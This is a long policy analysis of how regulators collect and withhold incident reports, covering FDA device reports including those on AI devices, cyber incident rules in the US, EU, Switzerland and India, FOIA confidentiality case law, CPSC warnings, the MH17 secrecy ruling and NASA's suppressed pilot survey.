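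The fraction of device adverse events that get reported is unknown. Hospitals have to notice that a device was involved, and much of what they notice reaches the FDA only through the manufacturer. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys and count people instead of events, so they don't yield a reporting fraction, but they do suggest that many events go unreported. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, an advocacy piece, argues that a system under manufacturers' control severely undercounts harm.

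Some reports also describe events that the device did not cause. Companies must report when a device may have contributed to a death or injury, and often nobody can examine the device afterwards. In one of the stapler lawsuits, someone had thrown the stapler away after the operation.

Duplicate reports inflate the count of adverse events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files will contain four records of it. *Adverse events associated with basivertebral nerve radiofrequency ablation* examined a treatment for back pain that uses heat to destroy a nerve in the spine. Removing duplicates reduced its 201 reports to 96.

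MAUDE also doesn't record how many times each device was used. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* looked at several devices that treat irregular heartbeats with electric pulses. It could give the share of each device's reports that involved a stroke, for example, but not the risk of a stroke per procedure. Strokes can be rare and still make up a large share of a device's reports if the device has few other problems.

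Researchers can sometimes get exposure data elsewhere. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* studied a gel that doctors inject to protect the rectum during radiotherapy for prostate cancer, and used yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer. Dividing reports by sales gives a reported rate, which is more useful than a count. But this rate depends on the company sharing its figures, and it is not a base rate until it is corrected for under-reporting.

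### What an implant registry adds

An implant registry records every patient who receives a certain kind of implant, including those who have no trouble with it. If a registry contains 10,000 operations using one hip implant, and 600 of those patients need the implant replaced within five years, its five-year failure rate is 6%. If another implant has a rate of 2% among similar patients, surgeons have good reason to prefer the second one. In MAUDE, the same 600 failures might appear as 150 reports or as 700, depending on how many go unreported and how many are reported twice, and the 9,400 successful operations would not appear.

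Heart valves show how the two systems can work together badly. The Sapien 3 is a replacement valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel. Its maker, Edwards Lifesciences, said the FDA required every patient who received one to be tracked, so the registry counted both patients and deaths. But another exemption let Edwards report deaths from the registry to the FDA in batches, with up to 297 deaths in one filing. It reported more than 1,800 deaths this way from 2016 to early 2019. The valve's recipients had serious heart disease, and some would have died with any treatment, so the public could not tell whether 1,800 was high or low without the number of patients.

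Edwards said the arrangement prevented duplicate reports. Abbott, which makes a clip for leaking heart valves, also said it could not tell whether it had already reported a death, because the registry data had no patient identifiers. The FDA added that registry entries often lack the detail it wants in a death report. Registries are therefore better for measuring how often an implant fails than for explaining a particular failure, so a regulator may well want individual reports too. MAUDE now marks reports that come from registries or health records under an exemption, so users can at least recognise them.

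Registries cover only certain implants. Everhart and colleagues proposed a broader alternative, adding each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and electronic health records. Researchers could then count the patients who received a device and look for later harm without waiting for anyone to file a report.

### Europe

European manufacturers have less time to report than American ones. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, they must notify a national authority within two days of a serious threat to public health, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. They have 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

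These reports go to separate national authorities. The EU has been building a shared database, EUDAMED, with a module for vigilance, the European term for reporting and following up device incidents. That module was not yet running when *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* compared regulators' records on AI devices. The study had to adapt its searches to each database because the terms, device names and search functions differed, and the amount of detail varied by country. Tighter deadlines may help European regulators act sooner, but outsiders still had no single place to find the reports.

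### Reports on AI-enabled devices

The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). Lunde found that researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. With so little evidence from before the devices went on sale, reports from hospitals and manufacturers matter more.

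Reports about AI devices are hard to find because device classifications have no codes specific to AI. *Current challenges* therefore screened entries by hand and studied samples of the larger sets. It also tried automated language analysis, but this was not accurate enough. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched MAUDE reports published up to August 2024 for the names of manufacturers and their devices, then sorted the problems into 27 broad categories. The software category combines ordinary programs with AI systems, so it can't separate a wrong judgement by a model from a crashed program.

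For each device, that study recorded whether MAUDE contained a report of each kind of problem. These records can show which kinds of problems users have had, and researchers can compare them with recalls. They cannot show how often a device fails, or whether a device with no reports is safe, little used or poorly monitored.

The count also depends heavily on the definition. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under product codes for standalone software, out of 5.1 million for all devices. It left out software built into other machines. The codes for what went wrong do not separate out AI failures either. In October 2026, openFDA, the agency's data service for programmers, listed about 250,000 reports of incorrect or imprecise readings and about 10,000 of a "computer software problem". A report of a wrong measurement by an AI tool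 could fall under either heading, and most of the reports of incorrect or imprecise readings probably have nothing to do with AI.

Some AI errors may never lead to a report. When a surgical stapler jams, the surgeon sees it immediately. If an AI tool fails to flag a tumour on a scan, the doctor may find the cancer a year later and treat it as an ordinary missed diagnosis. To link the missed diagnosis to the tool, someone would have to go back to the original scan and check whether the tool had flagged the tumour.

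## Cyber incident reports to national authorities

A company under cyberattack can turn to a computer emergency response team (CERT), often a national body, which handles reports of cyber incidents. In some countries a larger cyber agency does this work, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States. A cyber agency wants to hear about an attack while the attackers may still be inside the network, whereas device reports to the FDA mostly describe events that are already over. The agency therefore has better reasons for secrecy than the FDA had, but those reasons justify withholding some kinds of information much more than others.

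### What an agency does with a report

Suppose a water company finds that its billing system has ransomware, software that locks files so criminals can demand payment. The company sends the national agency a copy of the malicious file, the internet addresses the attackers used and its best guess about how they got in. Analysts compare these details with other reports. If a hospital reported the same addresses the day before, the two attacks probably belong to one campaign, and the agency can tell other organisations what to look for.

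In November 2026, CISA introduced a new reporting form to make such links easier to spot (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The form asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking staff). It describes the attackers' actions using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained that what one organization detects helps protect others.

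Secrecy helps during this work. Attackers who learn that the water company has noticed them may destroy evidence or switch to a way in that nobody has found. If other systems still have the weakness they used, a public description could help other criminals find it. The company might also put off asking for help if its request would make the news.

These concerns came up in 2022, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, proposed requiring listed companies to disclose important cyber incidents publicly within four business days. Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul (2022), in *'Cyclops Blink' Shows Why the SEC's Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule Could Undermine*, objected that the proposal made no exception for active police investigations. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied to critics that public disclosure would benefit investors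 and cybersecurity more broadly in ways that confidential reports to CISA would not. The SEC adopted the rule in 2023, but allowed companies to delay disclosure if the attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

### The US law on critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Until then the government had relied on voluntary cooperation, and attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

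Under the U.S. Code, an organisation that the law covers must report an incident to CISA within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" the incident occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, even if the attack itself was too minor to need a report. It must also update CISA until it has fully resolved the incident.

CISA has to define which organisations and incidents the law covers. Its April 2024 proposal included any organisation in 16 critical sectors that is not a small business, plus some smaller ones, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. An incident would count if it did one of four things:

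- caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by exposing data, altering them or shutting down a system
- seriously affected safety and resilience
- significantly disrupted operations
- involved a significant compromise of a third party

These criteria depend on impact, so an attack the company blocked in time would generally not count. CISA's figures would therefore leave out most near misses.

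The law gives organisations a safe harbour, a promise that the act of reporting, or the information reported, will not be used against them in specified ways. The table gives the operative words from the U.S. Code.

| Threat to the reporter | Words of the law | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Reports shall "be exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5" | CISA may still release information that does not identify the victim |
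| Action by regulators | Governments may not use a report "to regulate, including through an enforcement action" | Regulators may act on what they learn elsewhere, or on the report itself if they accept CISA reports in place of their own |
| Use in court | No report may be "received in evidence, subject to discovery, or otherwise used in any trial" | Courts can still see records that the company did not create solely for the report |
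| Lawsuits over the report itself | "No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" | Customers can still sue over the attack |

Section 552 is the Freedom of Information Act, and the exemption also overrides state and local public-records laws. In court, a company's report to CISA can't be used as evidence, but that protection doesn't extend to its server logs and internal emails about the same attack. Prosecutors may also use reports to pursue crimes arising from the incident, which mainly affects the attackers.

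The same exemption from public-records laws covers reports that organisations send to CISA voluntarily. An older law, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024), also protects voluntary submissions about infrastructure security, including the sender's identity, if they include a written request for protection.

### What CISA must publish

CIRCIA requires CISA to "publish quarterly unclassified, public reports that describe aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". The U.S. Code does not require these reports to include the number of incidents. CISA could probably meet this requirement with a few pages explaining that attackers increasingly get in through old firewalls, which would be useful to a security manager but would not let anyone calculate a rate.

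Congress requires CISA to brief four congressional leaders and two committees every month on "the total number of reports submitted" in the previous month, divided into mandatory and voluntary reports. Part of each briefing has to be unclassified, and CISA may base its quarterly reports on that part. CISA could therefore publish the monthly totals with almost no extra work.

CISA must publish how many times it requested information from, or issued a subpoena to, an organisation it suspected of failing to report an incident. The law does not require a public count of the reports CISA receives.

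CISA could also release more than totals. The exemption from public-records laws stops outsiders from demanding a report, but does not stop CISA from publishing information taken from it. Congress seems to have expected some publication, because the U.S. Code requires CISA to "anonymize the victim who reported the information" when it makes information public. Another provision requires CISA to look for ways to use incident data to support university research. Publishing de-identified records therefore appears to be legal, although a company may designate its report as commercial and proprietary information, which could make officials cautious about releasing details.

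### The delayed rule

CIRCIA's reporting duties begin only on the dates that CISA sets in a final rule, and that rule is late. The law required it within 18 months of the proposal, by October 2025. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) gave a new target of May 2026. The target moved to September after a shutdown of CISA's parent department disrupted the schedule. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino, and CISA had apparently not published the rule by early December.

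Such a review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein and colleagues, so it could last until the end of December. Companies would probably not have to start reporting immediately. In *CIRCIA*, the Congressional Research Service expected CISA to wait some months after publication so that Congress could review the rule. The first mandatory reports from companies are therefore unlikely before 2027. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

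Many organisations that commented on the proposal wanted a narrower rule that fits better with existing ones. Companies already report to many parts of the government. Defence contractors, for example, must tell the Department of Defense about cyber incidents within 72 hours under a 2013 rule (P'ng, 2025). Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the government's finding that 22 federal agencies require such reports and only three accept another agency's form.

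This overlap could also inflate the statistics, because one attack on a hospital could appear in the records of several agencies. CIRCIA offers a partial solution by requiring any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to send it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA could then match the duplicates and count the attack once. The law also lets a company skip the CISA report if it has to send a substantially similar one to another agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. The 2024 proposal did not name any existing requirement that would qualify.

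Too many reports could also be a problem. At public meetings in June 2026, several speakers warned that the proposed definition of an incident would overwhelm CISA with reports of little value. GAO, the audit office of Congress, said that hiring more staff to review, analyse and share reports was one step that could help. The FDA once had a similar problem with device reports, and responded by accepting spreadsheets that it kept out of its public database.

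Healey argues that governments will fail to align their reporting rules until they work out which decisions the reports are meant to inform, since those decisions determine the deadlines and the questions on the form. What an agency plans to publish also affects what data it needs, because it must have exposure figures to calculate rates, though not to issue warnings.

### From a European company to ENISA

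The EU's NIS2 law requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health care to report significant incidents. Under Article 23, an organisation must warn its national authority or CERT within 24 hours of learning of an incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month of that notification. The authority may tell the public about the incident, or make the organisation do so, if this is needed to deal with the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

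The details of most incidents stay with the national authority. Every three months, each country sends the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a summary with anonymised and aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses. When an incident affects several countries, however, the authority must tell ENISA and the other countries about it. ENISA shares its findings with two groups of national officials every six months.

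ENISA must report to the European Parliament every two years on the state of cybersecurity in the EU, but NIS2 does not require the report to include incident counts by country or sector. ENISA can publish such data safely, however. For years it has released anonymised statistics on incidents at telecom companies, including their causes and the user hours lost.

Uneven national laws will make any early EU totals hard to interpret. Countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but Austria did so only with its Network and Information System Security Act 2026, according to *Cyber-Sicherheit* (2026), an article in the Austrian interior ministry's magazine *Öffentliche Sicherheit*. The act covers energy, transport, health care, public administration, digital infrastructure and water, among other sectors. If Austria's reports rise after the act takes effect, the wider reporting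 duty may be the main reason. The interior ministry (BMI) also publishes a national overview, *Bericht Cybersicherheit für das Jahr 2025* (2026).

### Switzerland's published counts

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 24 hours since April 2025. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes the number of mandatory reports every six months. It received 145 in the second half of 2025 and 200 in the first half of 2026, according to the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) and *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026).

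The NCSC also gives each sector's share of the reports. The table shows the shares for the second half of 2025 and the approximate number of reports calculated from each.

| Sector | Share of mandatory reports | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 25% | 36 |
| IT and telecoms | 18% | 26 |
| Banks and insurers | 15.7% | 23 |
| All other sectors | 41.3% | 60 |

The NCSC does not compare these figures with the number of organisations required to report in each sector, so they do not show which sector is least secure. The ranking of sectors also changes quickly when the numbers are this small. In the first six months of the reporting duty, finance led with 19% of the 164 reports the NCSC received.

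The increase from 145 reports to 200 is equally hard to interpret. Attacks may have become more common, or more operators may have learned about the duty to report. In its review of 2025, the NCSC (2026) concluded that the system was working because operators reported attacks on time and used the right tools, but it could judge timeliness only for attacks that were reported.

Some of the numbers are so low that attacks were probably missed or not reported. About 10% of the mandatory reports in the second half of 2025 involved data theft, or roughly 15 cases across the country's entire critical infrastructure. Attackers who copy files have good reason to stay hidden, and the victim may not notice for months. The count of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it stops working, is more believable. They made up 16% of reports, or about 23 cases, and both customers and staff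 can see when a website is down. Operators may still not have reported some of these attacks.

Publishing only percentages also makes discrepancies hard to resolve. The NCSC's press release put ransomware at 9% of mandatory reports. The full German-language report, BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026), issued by the same agency on the same day, put it at about 7%. The gap is only about three cases and may reflect a different way of sorting them. If the agency published a list of de-identified records, readers could find out which figure was right.

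Mandatory reports also cover only some of the incidents the agency learns of. The NCSC learned of 57 ransomware incidents in that half-year, but only 10 to 13 of the mandatory reports involved ransomware, so it must have learned of most of the 57 through voluntary reports. It received 29,006 voluntary reports in the same period, about nine-tenths of them from private individuals. The remaining 2,900 or so came from companies, associations and public bodies, and were 20 times as numerous as the mandatory reports. Many of these were probably fraud attempts that would not meet the threshold for a mandatory report.

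### India

India requires organisations to report cyber incidents to its national agency, CERT-In, within six hours, one of the shortest deadlines. Healey calls this rule especially onerous.

In November 2023 the Indian government added CERT-In to the list of intelligence and security organisations exempt from the Right to Information Act, the country's public-records law. People can still request information about alleged corruption or human rights violations, but not ordinary incident reports. The exemption covers the whole agency, whereas the American one covers the reports. An Indian researcher who wants to know how CERT-In sorts or checks its reports may therefore have no legal way to find out, even if the answer would not identify any victim. CERT-In does publish yearly totals by type of incident, but outsiders have little means of checking them.

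### Which information needs protection

The agencies' best argument for secrecy is that published details can help attackers and expose victims. Whether they do depends on what kind of details the agency publishes and when.

| Information | Would it help attackers? | Would it expose the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Network design and unfixed weaknesses | Yes, until the victim repairs them and sometimes afterwards | Often |
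| Technical traces of the attackers | Yes, by showing them what defenders know | Rarely |
| Name of the victim | Mainly during the attack | Yes |
| Sector, method of attack and quarter | Very little | Only if few organisations fit the description |
| National total | No | No |

The argument is strongest for network designs and unfixed weaknesses. According to Fein and colleagues, some speakers at CISA's meetings feared that the agency would create a valuable target by collecting these details from thousands of companies. CISA acknowledged the concern and appeared open to asking for less. The concern is a good reason to collect fewer details and store them securely, but it doesn't affect whether CISA should publish a count.

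Publishing technical traces, such as the addresses that attackers used, warns the attackers, who can switch to new addresses, but keeping the traces secret leaves other organisations unprotected. CIRCIA requires CISA to check each report immediately for links to a continuing threat and to share anonymised traces with those who can use them.

Agencies can publish useful lessons without identifying victims. The Swiss NCSC reported that the ransomware group Akira had become more active in late 2025, partly by exploiting a weakness in SonicWall security devices. The weakness had been public since 2024, but some organisations had not followed all of the manufacturer's instructions for fixing it. The NCSC named no victims, and attackers learned little from the report because they were already using the weakness.

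A victim's name is most sensitive during the attack. Afterwards, the main risks of publishing it are damage to the victim's reputation and lawsuits, rather than help to attackers. Those risks are real and might discourage companies from reporting. US authorities already name many victims of cyberattacks in the state breach portals and the federal list of large health breaches.

The argument hardly applies to totals. Criminals can learn more about where defences are weak from their own successes and failures than from figures by sector. A more serious problem is that a figure can identify the victim when very few organisations fit the category. If an agency reported one ransomware attack on a Swiss airport in a particular quarter, local journalists could probably work out which airport it was. The agency could avoid this by combining airports with other transport companies or by publishing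 the figure for a whole year.

CISA therefore has little security reason to withhold its totals once mandatory reporting begins. Atlantic Council's *Counting the Costs* (2025), which proposes a single office for cyber statistics, argues that US policymakers lack the data to tell whether the harm from cyber incidents is rising or falling. The monthly totals that CISA will have to send Congress could help show which, particularly if the agency published them by sector alongside the number of organisations that have to report.

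## Laws and agency choices that keep reports secret

When an authority publishes nothing, outsiders can still request its incident reports under a public-records law. The request can fail because another law protects the reports, and a disputed request can take years. Secrecy laws are only one reason agencies publish little. Many could legally publish totals or anonymised records but choose not to.

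### A request for one incident report

Take again the pharmacy chain whose AI agent doubled a patient's dose of a blood thinner, and suppose the chain had to report the case to a US federal regulator. A journalist asks for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials find it and check it against the act's exemptions. Three are likely to matter:

- Exemption 3 applies when another federal law requires secrecy, as CIRCIA does for cyber incident reports. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) lists the laws that courts have accepted.
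- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.
- Exemption 6 protects personal privacy, which would cover the patient's name and medical details.

If a report may contain confidential business information, the regulator normally consults the company before releasing anything. The company will probably want more of the report withheld than officials would.

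When only part of a document is exempt, the act requires agencies to separate that part and release the rest (Holzerland and Mulvey, 2024, *Foreseeable Harm*). Agencies may also withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. Congress added this rule in 2016, and courts now expect agencies to explain what harm releasing the particular record would cause, according to *Foreseeable Harm Standard* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

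The journalist can sue to obtain the report, and the chain can sue to stop its release. The chain's case would rest on the Trade Secrets Act, which bars agencies from releasing anything that Exemption 4 covers, according to a legal article on Mondaq. The regulator therefore risks a lawsuit whether it releases too much or too little.

### What counts as confidential business information

According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, limits the term "trade secret" to secret and valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used in making a product. In a case about car airbags, the court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, the fact that software doubled a dose would not be a trade secret, even though the code that calculates doses might be.

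Most disputes concern the other part of the exemption, which covers confidential commercial information. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit treated nuclear safety reports as commercial because their release could affect the power companies' business. In a 2023 case about contractors' names, it held that such consequences are not enough and that the information must be commercial in itself. The journalist could argue that an overdose is a medical event, however badly it affects the chain's sales. The number of prescriptions the agent processed, which a researcher would need to calculate a rate, looks more commercial.

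If the information is commercial, it must also be confidential. Courts have changed the test for this twice since 1974.

In *National Parks* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Later courts also protected information whose release would make a government programme less effective.

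**Critical Mass (1992).** In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports on nuclear plants. The Institute for Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had given the reports to the commission voluntarily, according to a Department of Justice account. The institute had compiled them from candid comments by plant workers, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). A lower court twice ruled that the commission could withhold the reports, and the D.C. Circuit twice reversed it. The full D.C. Circuit then ruled that the commission could withhold them. It kept the National Parks test for information that companies must supply, but held that commercial information they supply voluntarily would be confidential if they did not normally release it to the public.

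**Argus Leader (2019).** Argus Leader Media asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from food stamps. The department first refused under a law protecting some food-stamp data, but an appeals court held that the law did not cover these figures. The department then claimed Exemption 4. After a two-day trial, the judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocery trade group intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court.

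The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test because "confidential" in the act simply meant private or secret. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The food-stamp figures, which had failed the competitive-harm test, met the new standard.

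The table applies the three tests to the pharmacy chain's report, assuming that its contents are commercial.

| Test | If the law required the report | If the chain reported voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| National Parks | The account of the error probably becomes public. The number of prescriptions stays secret if the chain shows that rivals could exploit it. | The regulator has a stronger case for secrecy, because the chain could stop reporting. |
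| Critical Mass | Same as under National Parks. | Everything the chain does not normally publish stays secret. |
| Argus Leader | The report stays secret if the chain keeps such details private and the regulator has promised confidentiality. | Same as for a required report. |

Under *National Parks*, the chain's duty to report weakens the argument that publication would stop information from reaching the agency, but does not defeat it, because a company that must report an overdose can still describe it in two vague sentences. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would keep receiving reports of the same quality if it disclosed them.

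The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm may restore some of what the Supreme Court removed. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) summarizes an August ruling in which the judge let the government withhold parts of documents that came from the meat company Tyson Foods, but also found that releasing them would foreseeably cause competitive harm. An agency could try to avoid the question of foreseeable harm by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits disclosure.

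Argus Leader also gives regulators some control over what stays secret. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises that information loses its confidential character if the agency told companies beforehand that it would publish it. The pharmacy regulator could therefore print on its form that it will release the type of error, the outcome and the number of prescriptions, and Exemption 4 should then not protect those answers. The Department of Justice also says that a long history of protecting certain information can count as an implied promise to keep protecting it, so a regulator that starts out keeping reports secret may find it harder to publish them later.

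Litigation is a poor way to get timely statistics. The nuclear dispute lasted eight years from the request to the 1992 ruling, and the food-stamp dispute lasted seven years from the first court decision to the last. An AI product could go through many versions in that time.

### A law that delays warnings

Some laws slow the release of information without forbidding it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects reports of dangerous products. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to notify a company before releasing information that would let consumers identify the company or its product. The company can then challenge the accuracy and fairness of the information, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. It can also sue to prevent the release. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) notes that the same procedure applies to public-records requests.

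Public Citizen argues that the CPSC usually avoids the problem by issuing vague statements. For example, a warning about inclined sleepers for babies did not name Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, so parents who owned one may not have realised that the warning applied to them. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the agency's slowness in releasing helpful information led to more deaths, although it is hard to know how many deaths naming the product would have prevented.

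The next big dispute involved Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which could pull children, pets and objects underneath it. Peloton reported the problem to the CPSC in March 2021, and the CPSC warned the public on 17 April, between two and seven weeks later. According to a 2021 statement on the National Law Review's website, written from the agency's side, section 6(b) made the CPSC negotiate with companies, "often for weeks", before issuing any safety warning, and no other federal health and safety agency had to do this.

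Peloton itself caused a much longer delay. According to Product Safety Letter's *Peloton to Pay $19M+ to Settle Reporting and Post-Recall Sales Allegations* (2023), the CPSC alleged that the company had known of incidents since December 2018. When it reported them over two years later, it knew of more than 150, including a child's death and 13 injuries. Peloton paid about $19 million to settle this charge and another about selling recalled treadmills. Prompt reporting could have brought the warning forward by years, compared with the weeks that repealing section 6(b) might have saved.

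Section 6(b) lets the CPSC issue a warning without a company's agreement if the agency makes a formal health and safety finding. Critics sometimes overstate the law. A Los Angeles Times (2021) column described it as in effect preventing warnings that the company has not approved, but the CPSC issued the Peloton warning without the company's agreement. Feldman (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, cited another such warning as proof that section 6(b) "is not a gag rule". The health and safety exception helps in an emergency, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants named records of routine failures, because the CPSC would have to give each company a chance to object.

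### Professional secrecy in Europe

European regulators often work under professional secrecy, a duty not to reveal what they learn from the people and companies they supervise. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted this duty in financial supervision, reasoning that people will give a regulator sensitive information only if they trust it. In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to aviation.

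The case began with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. In January 2018 two companies in the Dutch RTL media group asked their government for reports about Ukraine from the 2014 aviation occurrence database, to find out what the authorities had known. The infrastructure ministry found three reports about Ukrainian airspace and refused to release them, citing an EU regulation requiring "appropriate confidentiality" and a stricter Dutch law under which data from such reports "are not made public".

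In *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither the public nor the media has a right to information, in any form, that national authorities hold about an aviation occurrence. A country may therefore keep all such information secret. The court rejected RTL's argument that "appropriate" confidentiality could not mean total secrecy, particularly for a matter of great public importance.

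The court accepted that this restricts freedom of information, but considered the restriction proportionate because journalists remain free to look for the facts elsewhere and authorities may still choose to publish some of what they hold. The EU regulation lets countries publish individual occurrence reports after removing the names of people and organisations and any other details that could identify them. A separate law requires investigators to publish their final reports on accidents.

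The second reason is weaker in practice than in principle, because publication depends entirely on the authority, which may be the body that a journalist wants to scrutinise. Dutch law also seemed to rule out the voluntary publication that the judges relied on. The ruling interprets aviation law, so it does not settle how much secrecy other EU reporting schemes need. But it shows that the court will accept very broad secrecy when lawmakers present it as necessary for reporting.

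### Why agencies withhold what they could release

Agencies often don't publish incident reports mainly because nobody has required them to. Officials who release a table of incidents may face complaints from companies and questions from journalists, which they can avoid by leaving the data unpublished. Publishing also takes money. Reports arrive with duplicates, missing dates and inconsistent categories, and analysts who clean them up are not available to investigate urgent cases. Many US states' hospital reporting schemes lacked the money or staff for much analysis.

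The Atlantic Council's proposal for a single US office for cyber statistics partly addresses this problem. CISA's analysts have to help victims and stop attacks, so statistics will probably come second when they are busy. A separate office would have no emergencies to handle, but it would still need a legal right to obtain other agencies' data and publish the results. Otherwise, its database could be as private as theirs.

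Agencies also depend on the goodwill of the industries they oversee. In the Critical Mass case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission persuaded a judge that releasing the industry's safety reports would create "antagonism" and make the commission less effective, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991). The appeals court reversed that decision in 1991. The commission's worry was reasonable because the industry supplied those reports voluntarily. A regulator that can fine companies for not reporting needs their goodwill less, though it may still want frank answers and cooperation during investigations.

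Officials may also fear that the public will misread the figures, or that the figures will make them look bad. Outsiders cannot easily tell these two motives apart. Both could have contributed to NASA's decision to withhold the results of a large survey of pilots.

### NASA's pilot survey

The National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) was a NASA survey intended to produce the incident rates that most mandatory reporting schemes lack. NASA already ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but its voluntary reports could not show whether a danger was becoming more common. For NAOMS, NASA planned to interview a random sample of pilots at regular intervals. Interviewers asked how many flights and hours each pilot had recently flown and how often certain events had happened, so the answers could be used to calculate rates.

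NASA's contractor, the research institute Battelle, tested the method on 630 airline pilots. It concluded that 8,000 to 9,000 telephone interviews a year would be enough to detect a 10% change in the rate of an event. From April 2001 to December 2004, it interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots, including private pilots. The project cost $11.23 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008).

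The early results suggested that some events were more common than official records showed. In December 2002, the project team estimated that about 909 flights a year landed without clearance from the control tower. The voluntary reporting system had recorded 530 such landings in the previous year. If both figures were right, the voluntary system recorded about 58% of these landings. According to AviationPros, a source told the Associated Press that pilots had reported at least twice as many bird strikes and near collisions in the air as other government systems had recorded.

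These rates worried the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and made it doubt the survey's methods. In August 2003, NASA and FAA representatives agreed not to release any results until working groups of government and industry experts had reviewed them. NASA planned four meetings a year but held only two, in December 2003 and May 2004. The groups never saw the raw data, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), and could not agree on whether the results were valid. When the wider research programme ended, the project's managers spent their time moving the survey online and finding another organisation to run it. They handed it to the pilots' union in January 2007. Nobody was working to release the existing results, even though there had been no decision to keep them secret permanently.

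The AP spent more than 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act, SpaceNews reported. NASA refused, warning in its final letter that release could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. The AP published the story on 22 October 2007 and also reported that NASA had told Battelle to delete the data from its computers.

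Congress called a hearing within days. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, said he regretted any impression that the agency had put commercial interests ahead of safety. NASA changed its explanation and now argued that the data contained confidential business information and could identify pilots. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2007), the committee's staff could not find anyone at NASA or Battelle who could explain what was commercially sensitive. NASA also found no record of the industry objecting to publication, so officials seem to have been protecting airlines without being asked. The pilots' union opposed releasing the raw data but supported an analysis.

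The concern about pilots was more serious because someone might still have recognised a pilot or an airline from an unusual combination of answers, even though Battelle had removed pilots' names within 24 hours of each interview. Pilots in the survey also lacked the limited immunity from punishment that the voluntary reporting system offers. This was a good reason to edit the data before release, which was possible from the start. GAO noted that other agencies have ways to give researchers access to sensitive data.

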